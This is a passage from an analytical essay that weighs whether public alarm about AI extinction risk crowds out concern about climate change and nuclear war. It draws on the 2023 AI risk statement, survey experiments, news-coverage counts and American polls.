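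There is also little sign that these concerns compete for protesters. Beyond Nuclear International's *Time for a course correction?* (2026) contrasts the hundreds of thousands who joined disarmament rallies in the 1980s with the dozens who come now. It cites the climate strikes of 2019 and the No Kings protests of 2025 to show that people are still willing to march. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, describes campaigns against nuclear weapons as episodic and says their peaks depend on world events and determined organisers. The disarmament crowds disappeared long before ChatGPT, so alarm about superintelligence can't have drawn them away, although it might make them harder to bring back.

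People who warn about superintelligence tend to be closer to the nuclear cause than to the climate movement. Many of them regard nuclear war as another existential risk, so nuclear specialists can find sympathetic listeners among them as well as competitors for grants. Concern about climate change gets less sympathy. In *Rationality and climate change*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where many people worry about AI, one contributor explained that climate change was no less important in absolute terms, but that people had lost enthusiasm for it after comparing it with AI and other causes. The contributor added that advocates with low standards of evidence put readers off a cause.

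Distrust also runs in the other direction. One person concerned about the climate wrote that they trusted effective altruism's other priorities less because of gaps in how the movement's members discuss climate change. Another said that thoughtful friends dismissed the whole movement as "the paperclip people", after a thought experiment in which a superintelligence turns everything into paperclips. These are only individual remarks, but they fit Byrnes's description of people judging a cause by what else its advocates believe. The same process can help several causes if they share a trusted advocate. Stephen Hawking, whom Acemoglu named among those alarmed by superintelligence, also warned about nuclear weapons and climate change, so people who respected him on one subject had some reason to listen to him on the others.

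## The 2023 extinction statement and the Zurich experiments

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which mentioned two of Hawking's three warnings, AI and nuclear war. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

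The sentence contains no argument that AI could cause extinction. It relies on most people already regarding nuclear war as a danger that governments should work to prevent. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". This is a stronger claim, since two dangers can both be priorities without being equally large. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb, and that AI needed as much effort as the world had put into cooperating on nuclear risk.

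This comparison works only on people who fear nuclear war, so campaigners who use it have a reason to sustain that fear. If readers find extinction from AI absurd, the comparison could still do harm through the dilution Pinker described.

The statement doesn't mention climate change, although prominent people who work on the issue signed it. They included Alan Robock and the writer Bill McKibben, who warned about global warming in a 1989 book. Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Bill Gates also signed. These signatories had their own causes to protect, and they either saw little danger to those causes or thought the warning was worth the risk.

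In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, David Meyer (2023) of *Fortune* asked McKibben why he had signed when doing so might take attention away from the climate cause. McKibben replied that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". In an email quoted in Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, he said it would be smart to think AI through "before it's all a done deal". McKibben was using climate change as a lesson in what happens when people ignore early warnings, and neither answer addresses whether the two causes compete for attention.

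The Center for AI Safety gave no reason for leaving climate change out of the sentence, so readers guessed. Under *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter thought climate change was a poor analogy because it is gradual and involves far more actors than nuclear weapons do. Another expected the American left to think the signatories cared too little about the climate, and the right to conclude that AI risk was as fake as climate change. A third would have preferred climate change to the other two examples because it is the one major risk that the world is handling fairly well. This commenter thought that asking for as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war receive was not asking for much.

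Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes an October 2023 *Guardian* report in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a signatory of the statement, made the comparison in the title. He suggested that oversight of AI could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### How Americans answered the comparison

The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the statement and found that 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the group then recruited another 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. The most common reason among the 342 who disagreed, given by 36 per cent, was that other things mattered more, and many named climate change. Of those who disagreed, 43 per cent of the younger half gave this reason, compared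 with 28 per cent of the older half. One respondent wrote that resources for AI should go to climate change and social movements instead.

These people had just read a sentence that ranked AI with nuclear war and didn't mention climate change, and they cited climate change as a reason to reject it. If the two concerns were competing, concern about the climate was the stronger one. But Rethink Priorities did not analyse the comments of people who agreed with the statement, and any displacement would be more likely among them. The sample was also unrepresentative of the country, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

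### Objections from critics

Some experts objected on the day the statement appeared. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computing researchers, pointed out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the pandemic was still going on, that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They argued that if the signatories thought AI equally pressing, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once.

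This argument is about urgency and doesn't assume that people can only worry about so much. But Lazar and colleagues also wrote that the future of AI is perhaps more within our collective control than pandemics, nuclear war and climate change are. If so, an hour of effort may achieve more on AI than on the others, which is a reason to prioritise it.

In the Noema essay, Blake Richards of McGill University and three other AI researchers came closer to a theory of displacement. They accepted that most people who raise the alarm are sincere. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that academics can't study every risk, and that funding goes to whatever society calls a priority. They added that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so they end up focusing on the same things.

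The point about cues is the most interesting part of their case. Even if each person could follow ten dangers, they might all follow the same two because everyone else did. A society could then pay attention to fewer dangers than any one of its members is able to follow, and surveys of how much individuals can worry about would miss this. But concern about climate change or nuclear war would suffer only if superintelligence became one of the few subjects that everyone follows and replaced one of those two.

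Richards and his co-authors were also less confident about this part of their argument. They wrote that making extinction from AI a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from AI's present harms, but only that it "seems likely" to distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They gave the example of asteroids. A strike could wipe out humanity, yet the world spends relatively little on preventing one and has concentrated on problems such as clean energy. The example shows that a society can set aside a danger it considers improbable, but not that talk about asteroids, including frightening films, ever drew attention or resources away from climate change.

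That June the editors of *Nature* had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a rough guide. It has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he argued that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. Since many leading AI scientists put the risk far higher, he thought *Nature*'s editors were wrong to dismiss it.

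Price's principle is sound, but it only helps decide which dangers deserve some attention, while the distraction argument is about how to divide attention among them. Nuclear war and extreme warming pass his test too. If attention is scarce, a low threshold makes the shortage worse because more dangers qualify. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and recommends that people who work on AI's near and distant risks work together. That could work within AI, where both groups want to influence the same companies and regulators. It would help an arms control specialist less, because they need different expertise and have to persuade different officials.

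Jecker, Atuire and Bélisle-Pipon (2024) argued in a medical-ethics paper, *AI and the falling sky*, that the focus on extinction from AI brushes aside AI's benefits, its present harms, and existential risks unrelated to AI. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, gave nuclear weapons, climate change and emerging diseases as examples of existential risks in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. Their paper cites a Stanford analysis in which authors from the technology industry produced 71 per cent more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. This is evidence about who leads the debate on AI, but not about whether anyone thinks less about nuclear weapons. Jecker and her colleagues reasonably ask people to consider how the big risks compare, combine and rank, but people who do so may end up putting AI first.

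### What happened in the months after the statement

Few of these critics offered evidence that a distraction was happening. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, who was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, looked for such evidence in five places. Four concerned AI's present harms, and the fifth was a parallel from environmentalism.

New policies also addressed those harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased algorithms, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers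 said that existing bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. The executive order is fairly weak evidence against crowding out, because adding another subject to a long document is easy. Competition between subjects is more likely when officials have to decide which parts to enforce.

Google searches gave mixed results. The researcher estimated how searches for 14 topics and people connected with AI's present harms changed with interest in existential risk from AI, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the warnings, rose by 0.4 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest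 in AI ethics by 0.1, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, and an event such as a lawsuit or a television interview could easily have done so.

Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm of spring 2023 than before it. The quarrel may have made them better known, so alarm about extinction could have increased concern about biased algorithms. But the new followers may have only wanted to watch an argument, without becoming more interested in the issue.

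Funding for work on AI's present harms grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the alarm began. ChatGPT had also made every kind of work on AI more fashionable.

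In a parallel case, environmentalists seldom complain that climate change distracts people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Rich countries had mostly brought air pollution under control before they began to care about the climate, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. But deaths from dirty air might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention, and some environmentalists do make this kind of argument, as Stafford and Jones did in their complaint about plastic. Air pollution and climate change also share a cause, so a campaign against coal helps with both, whereas superintelligence has no such connection to carbon emissions.

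Together these findings make a sudden collapse of interest in AI's present harms very unlikely. They are not evidence about whether alarm about superintelligence crowds out concern about climate change or nuclear war, because neither was among the 14 search topics or a subject of the grants.

### The Zurich experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

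The Zurich researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

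Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how ratings from people who read the existential headlines differed from those of people who read none.

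| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability, existential risks (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.*

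The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms.

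The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. People who have just read about extinction may feel that a biased algorithm matters less by comparison. But the effect did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

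The third study could have missed a small distraction effect. Its published significance levels imply margins of error of about 0.25 to 0.3 points on the ten-point scales, so its results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of its three ratings of immediate harms.

That is reassuring about concern for AI's present harms, but the headlines were a weak stimulus. In the third study, they raised the rating of existential risks by only 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was not significant after the correction. If people can worry only a fixed amount, and the extra 0.31 points were offset by less worry about money, health, the climate and several other things at once, each drop would be too small for a study of this size to detect. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms and benefits.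 Taken literally, this is odd, since extinction is worse than almost anything, and it suggests that many of them did not have extinction vividly in mind.

Years of news about AI might have a larger effect than a few minutes' reading. But real campaigns may not have been much more powerful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

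The most important limit of the published results, for climate change and nuclear war, is that they concern only AI. A person might well find AI more dangerous in every respect after reading about extinction, and worry less about the climate as a result. The ratings are also judgements about what AI can do, so they do not measure worry directly, and they do not measure salience at all. One of Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes, the importance of other societal issues, is closer to what the critic needs, but the article gives no results for it. Their data are public, so other researchers could analyse that outcome.

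### Reactions to the experiments

Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who had objected on the day of the statement, praised the article and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes his explanation. The experiments did not change his mind, since he had already changed it more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments. He thought the second kind had not happened either, because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work even though they mostly refused to cooperate.

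The essay calls the result "rather definitive", which is too strong. It also says the headlines about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms, although that effect was significant only in the first study. One commenter thought the finding might hold for people with a superficial interest in AI but not for committed members of either camp, who can be very dismissive of each other. Another noted that the essay leaves open whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. One of the Zurich groups read only about present harms, so the data to check this should exist.

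The third study partly replicated the first two, but no other team appears to have replicated the work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the matter contested. It takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

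### An experiment on climate change and nuclear war

To test the critic's argument, researchers could keep the Zurich design and change the questions. One group would read articles about superintelligence, and another would read equally long articles about something harmless, such as archaeology. Both groups would rate how much they worry about superintelligence, climate change, nuclear war, money, health and other subjects before and after reading. If worry about superintelligence rose and worry about climate change and nuclear war fell, the critic would be right about the people in the study. If worry about money and health fell instead, people's capacity for worry would be limited, but premise 2 would be false.

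An experiment with two more groups could test Pinker's claim about dilution on the wording of the 2023 statement. One group would read about nuclear war alone, and the other would read the same text with a mention of superintelligence added.

The researchers would need a separate measure of salience. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It estimated that 58 per cent of British adults would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9 per cent AI. Asking the same question after participants had read articles about superintelligence for several weeks would show whether AI had displaced the other dangers on their lists. Some participants should be free to name as many dangers as they like, because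 with a limit of three, anyone who already names three must drop one to add AI.

Measuring concern through donations requires similar care. Participants could receive a few dollars to keep or to divide among charities for the climate, nuclear disarmament and AI safety. If they couldn't keep any of the money, every dollar given to AI safety would have to come from the other two causes, and the experiment's design would itself produce crowding out.

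The exposure should last for months, with a further survey some time after it ends. Earlier research suggests that the articles would have some effect. *Paper Summary*, which describes a study in the United States and the Netherlands, reports that mass media items raised awareness of existential risk from AI.

The study would also have to be large. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent level, is about

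n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1, which would be about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, each group needs about 1,570 people. For an effect half that size it needs about 6,270. Even the pandemic seems to have changed worry about the climate only slightly, so the larger number is the safer choice.

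## News coverage of AI and climate change, 2021 to 2026

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the critic's best evidence comes from counts of news stories. Since 2021, AI has taken up much more of the limited space for stories, which journalists call the news hole, and climate change has taken up much less.

For *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the news media at Oxford, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets through Media Cloud, an open-source platform for analysing news. From January 2025 to June 2026, about 10 per cent of their stories mentioned AI and about 2 per cent mentioned climate change. Simon calls the near-disappearance of climate coverage baffling but does not blame AI for it.

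Only about 0.05 per cent of stories mentioned both AI and climate change. If the two subjects were unrelated, the share would be about four times as high, since 10 per cent of 2 per cent is 0.2 per cent. AI stories therefore seldom mention climate change, even though the data centres that run AI use a great deal of electricity. Some stories may discuss a data centre's emissions without using the phrase "climate change".

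Other counts also show climate coverage falling. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder tracks the terms "climate change" and "global warming" in 131 newspapers, radio stations and television outlets in 59 countries. It reports in *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) that coverage fell by 14 per cent in 2025, to 38 per cent below its 2021 peak. The American media watchdog FAIR searched 248 American online outlets for "climate change", also using Media Cloud. It reports in Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) that the phrase appeared in 2.4 per cent of stories in 2021, 1.3 per cent in 2025 and 1.1 per cent in the first three months of 2026.

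Global coverage of climate change fell further in the first five months of 2026, to 35 per cent below the same months of 2025, according to the observatory's *We live in troubled times* (2026). Record heat then hit western Europe, a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures) developed, and a glacier collapse killed hundreds of people in Nepal and Tibet. By August, monthly coverage was only 2 per cent lower than a year earlier, and in the European Union it was 33 per cent higher, according to *Windfall war profits* (2026). Coverage over the first eight months was still down 25 per cent from the same period in 2025.

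AI stayed in the news that summer, so editors can evidently still cover climate change when something dramatic happens. But a critic could reply that climate coverage was slightly lower than in the previous summer, even though such events should have made it much higher.

### The fall began before ChatGPT

American climate coverage peaked in October 2021, 13 months before ChatGPT appeared, when 3.4 per cent of the stories in FAIR's series mentioned climate change. Global coverage of climate change in 2023 was the third-highest in the observatory's ranking of the 22 years since 2004, after 2021 and 2022. That was ChatGPT's first full year and the year of the extinction statement, so if alarm about AI was pushing climate change out of the news, the effect was still small by then.

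Global climate coverage in 2024 was already about 28 per cent below its 2021 level, calculated from the observatory's percentages (0.62 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.72). Most of the fall therefore came before 2025, the year Simon saw AI coverage surge.

The American figures fit the critic's argument better. FAIR found almost 32 per cent less climate coverage in 2025 than in 2024, which implies that climate change's share of stories was about 1.9 per cent in 2024. The share fell by about half a percentage point in the three years to 2024, and by slightly more than that in the following year. But 2025 was also the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency. In FAIR's series, climate change averaged 2.2 per cent of stories from January 2021 to November 2024, when Trump won the election, and 1.2 per cent from then until March 2026. Annual totals can't separate any effect of AI coverage from any effect of Trump's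 return.

The size of the fall depends partly on where the count starts. In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), the journalist Chris Mooney notes that the 2021 peak coincided with the postponed United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, for which reporters may have had a backlog of stories. Mike Schäfer, who studies climate communication at the University of Zurich, told Mooney that he would not overestimate the decline, partly because newspapers now publish fewer articles of every kind.

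Fewer articles overall can't be the whole explanation, because FAIR measured climate change as a share of all stories and still found a large fall. Climate Matters' *Decreasing Climate Media Coverage in the United States and Germany* also found the share falling in most of the outlets it tracked in both countries. Journalists may also now write about clean energy or net zero without using either of the observatory's search terms. But they haven't simply switched to "climate crisis", which fell from 0.4 per cent of stories in FAIR's American outlets in 2021 to 0.1 per cent in early 2026.

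Climate coverage has also fallen before. In the observatory's count, 2007, 2008 and 2009 all rank above 2025, while every year from 2010 to 2018 ranks below it. Coverage must therefore have dropped after 2009 and stayed low for most of a decade, without a boom in AI news to displace it. This pattern fits Downs's issue-attention cycle.

### What journalists and researchers blame

In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*, Max Boykoff, who leads the observatory, gives several reasons for the fall. Newsrooms have merged and shrunk. News space is finite, and the Trump administration has filled it with stories on many subjects. Editors may sense that readers are tired of climate stories, and the politics of climate science may make journalists reluctant to link a wildfire to warming. Boykoff accepts that stories compete for space, but he names the Trump administration,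 not AI, as the source of the competition.

Journalists give similar explanations. The head of Covering Climate Now, which helps newsrooms cover the climate, spoke to more than 30 climate journalists on five continents for the white paper *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026). They most often mentioned the difficulty of holding an audience's attention amid so much other news, such as the war with Iran, protests against immigration raids in Minneapolis, and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The white paper mentions AI only as a help to climate coverage. The investigative outlet DeSmog found that stories about AI's data centres and the technology billionaires behind them brought new readers to its climate reporting.

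Some of the decline in climate coverage comes directly from staff cuts. Grist's *The Planet Is Overheating, But You Might Not Know It* reports that CBS laid off most of its climate team in late 2025 and that *The Washington Post* dismissed more than a dozen climate reporters and editors in early 2026. DW's *Climate coverage shrinks amid Trump's clean energy misinfo* (2025) reports that almost 3,500 local American newspapers have closed since 2005. Closures reduce coverage of every subject, while cutting climate specialists probably reduces climate coverage more than other coverage.

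Evidence that readers are tired of climate news is mixed. A reporter at a large international outlet told Covering Climate Now that nobody was reading the outlet's stories about new climate studies, while the BBC's climate editor said pieces on heat pumps and wind turbines drew huge audiences. The war in Ukraine may also have reduced climate coverage in Europe. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, a member of the observatory's team, argued in a comment on Mooney's article that Russia's invasion put energy security ahead of the climate on the political agenda.

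People who study or report climate news for a living hardly mention AI when they explain the decline, which counts against the critic. The observatory's review of 2025 mentions "new algorithmic AI" once, in a list of things that surround climate news, and doesn't call it a cause. But this doesn't prove the critic wrong, because a war is easier to notice than a subject that takes up one more story a day, year after year, and an editor who replaces a departing climate reporter with one who covers AI may not describe it as a choice between the two subjects.

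### How much could AI have displaced?

Suppose an American news site published 1,000 stories a week in 2021, of which 24 mentioned climate change and 10 mentioned AI. In 2025 it still publishes 1,000, but 100 of them mention AI. The other 990 stories have to shrink to 900. If every subject loses the same proportion, climate stories fall from 24 to about 22. As a formula, this is

new climate share = old climate share × (1 − new AI share) ÷ (1 − old AI share)

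which gives 2.4% × 0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 2.2%. The share that FAIR actually found in 2025 was 1.3 per cent. Displacement in proportion would thus explain about 0.2 points of a fall of 1.1 points, or a fifth of it.

The 1 per cent starting share for AI is a guess, because Simon's comparison begins in 2025, but it barely affects the result. Climate change's share would have fallen to 2.16 per cent if no stories had mentioned AI in 2021, and to 2.27 per cent if 5 per cent had. The datasets also differ, since the 10 per cent for AI comes from Simon's 1,600 outlets and the 2.4 per cent for climate change from FAIR's 248. But even if AI had reached 20 per cent of stories in FAIR's outlets, proportional displacement would have left climate change at about 1.9 per cent.

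Even a fifth is probably too much, because a story that mentions AI in passing doesn't displace other coverage. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman collected 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Software removed passing mentions and false matches such as "Air India", leaving 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five. Pew Research Center (2025) likewise found that, among the news pages Americans visited that contained an AI term, most mentioned AI only briefly. If one in five of Simon's AI stories is really about AI, they make up about 2 per cent of the news, and proportional displacement would lower climate change's share by only about 0.05 percentage points. Many stories that mention climate change are presumably not about it either, so this doesn't show that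 the two subjects get equal coverage.

The critic can object that AI needn't have taken coverage from every subject in proportion. To explain the whole fall in climate coverage, AI would have had to take about five times as much from climate change as from the average subject. This is possible, since a science editor may choose between a story about a new AI model and one about melting ice, while the sports pages are unaffected. British tweets about the climate, for example, fell by far more than their proportional share during the first Covid lockdown.

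The war with Iran provides a rough check on how much coverage a large new subject takes from climate change. In March 2026, the first full month of the war, stories with the words "Iran" and "war" made up 10.5 per cent of American coverage in Media Cloud, about as much as AI in Simon's data. Climate change's share had reached its lowest point, just under 1 per cent, in January, before the war began, and was 1.1 per cent at the end of March. The war was also about oil, which could have led to more climate stories, but FAIR found that only 219 of the 5,012 stories mentioning Iran and oil or gas prices that month also mentioned climate change or renewable energy. Climate coverage did not visibly fall after the war began, perhaps because it was already too low to fall much further.

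Researchers could test AI's effect on climate coverage more directly with weekly counts of each outlet's stories. If outlets ran fewer climate stories in weeks when a company unexpectedly released an important AI model, and the pattern held after allowing for the season and other large stories, AI would be a likely cause. Zhu's equation would suit this test.

### How much AI news is about superintelligence?

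The critic's argument is about alarm over superintelligence, but most AI news is about other subjects. The best estimate comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), in which Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement. The researchers had a language model list the harms in each article and then sort them into categories.

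The model found harms in 16,312 articles. The table shows what share of those articles mentioned each kind.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as breaches of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.29% |
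| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.24% |
| Environmental, such as energy and water use | 1.86% |

Existential risks thus appeared in about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 per cent of the AI articles. These figures are approximate, because in a test sample the model put about one harm in seven into a plainly wrong category. The existential category also includes fears that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, so some of these stories may, like *Terminator 2*, remind people of nuclear war.

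If the same 3 per cent applied to Simon's data, about 0.3 per cent of all news stories would mention existential risk from AI. Even if each had replaced a story about climate change, they would account for only about a quarter of the fall in American climate coverage. If they had replaced stories on all subjects in proportion to each subject's share of coverage, climate change's share would have dropped by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

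Research on a single newspaper supports the same conclusion. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted articles in *The Wall Street Journal* that contained at least one term for AI and at least one for risk. Their share of the paper rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, most steeply after 2022. Shen used software to identify recurring subjects in these articles and matched them to seven broad categories of harm. Four categories had enough coverage to track from day to day: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. The category closest to superintelligence, the safety and failure of AI systems themselves, was not one of them. The rapid growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI risk evidently came from stories about other risks, though a business newspaper may well cover extinction less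 than others do.

Most AI news is not especially alarming. Piper and Pearman estimated that about 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 41 per cent of articles on other subjects from the same outlets. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found that industry largely led AI coverage. It also mentions Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which journalists give prominence to claims about extinction at the expense of present problems, including AI's use of energy and water. These two accounts can both be true, since readers may remember a few frightening articles longer than many reports about products and share prices.

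The counts of AI's harms end in 2024 and 2025, and talk of extinction has since become much more prominent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and a senior colleague publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Axios describes this as the moment extinction entered the mainstream conversation, after Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. An alarm that reached most people in September 2026 can't have caused a fall in climate coverage that began in 2021. It could still reduce climate coverage from now on, and the months after Coxon's resignation will test the critic's argument better than the five years before it.

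### Less climate news, but no less worry

The share of Americans who said they heard about global warming in the media at least once a week fell from 35 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in December 2025, according to Grist. These figures come from a long-running series of surveys by Yale and George Mason universities. For the latest report in the series, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), Anthony Leiserowitz, John Kotcher and colleagues surveyed 1,068 adults in April 2026. The share who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month had dropped to 39 per cent, from a high of 57 per cent a few years earlier. The share who heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month had also dropped, from 25 per cent to 17 per cent.

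Yet 66 per cent were still at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29 per cent who were very worried. Leiserowitz told Grist that the number of worried Americans had hardly changed. As in the pandemic, attention fell while worry held steady, but this time attention stayed low for years instead of months. This makes it less likely that worry fades soon after coverage drops. Worry might still have fallen if the weather had been milder, since 46 per cent of respondents said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, and such experience can keep people worried without news coverage.

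Voters worry about global warming as much as ever, but it has slipped down their list of priorities and now ranks 24th out of the 25 issues that Yale asks them about. Leiserowitz says other issues have overtaken it, and for liberal Democrats he named the protection of democracy, the treatment of immigrants and the disruption of government services. This is a kind of crowding out, but AI was not among the issues he named.

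Less news coverage of climate change could do harm even if people remain worried about it. Grist notes that when coverage of a subject declines, winning support for protests and new policies becomes harder. AI could add to this harm by taking up space that climate campaigners need, but judging by the figures above, AI of every kind probably accounts for a small part of the space they have lost, and superintelligence for very little of it.

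### Nuclear weapons in the news

News about nuclear weapons is harder to follow over time because it has no well-known equivalent of the observatory's monthly counts. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, published its annual data on the world's nuclear arsenals in June 2025. Its *Media Report* (2025) counted 8,520 online articles and broadcasts that covered the data in five days. The subject could still attract wide coverage in a year when AI was in about a tenth of all stories. But Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear sites only days before the data came out, which must have increased coverage, and a single week cannot show whether coverage is rising or falling.

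Anyone with access to Media Cloud could build the missing series on nuclear coverage by searching for "nuclear weapons" and "nuclear war" in the same outlets and months that Simon used. They would have to allow for the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the two rounds of fighting with Iran, which probably put nuclear weapons in the news more often than any campaign did. If nuclear coverage rose over the same years as AI coverage, the critic would have to explain why AI crowded out climate change but not nuclear war.

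## American polls on AI, climate change and nuclear war, 2023 to 2026

If fear of superintelligence crowds out older fears, Americans should have become less worried about climate change and nuclear war as they became more worried about AI. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI since ChatGPT appeared, but they have rarely asked about all three dangers together, and even more rarely repeated the question in the same words.

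In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens to rate nine possible causes of human extinction separately, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned that each would end the human race.

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
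| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

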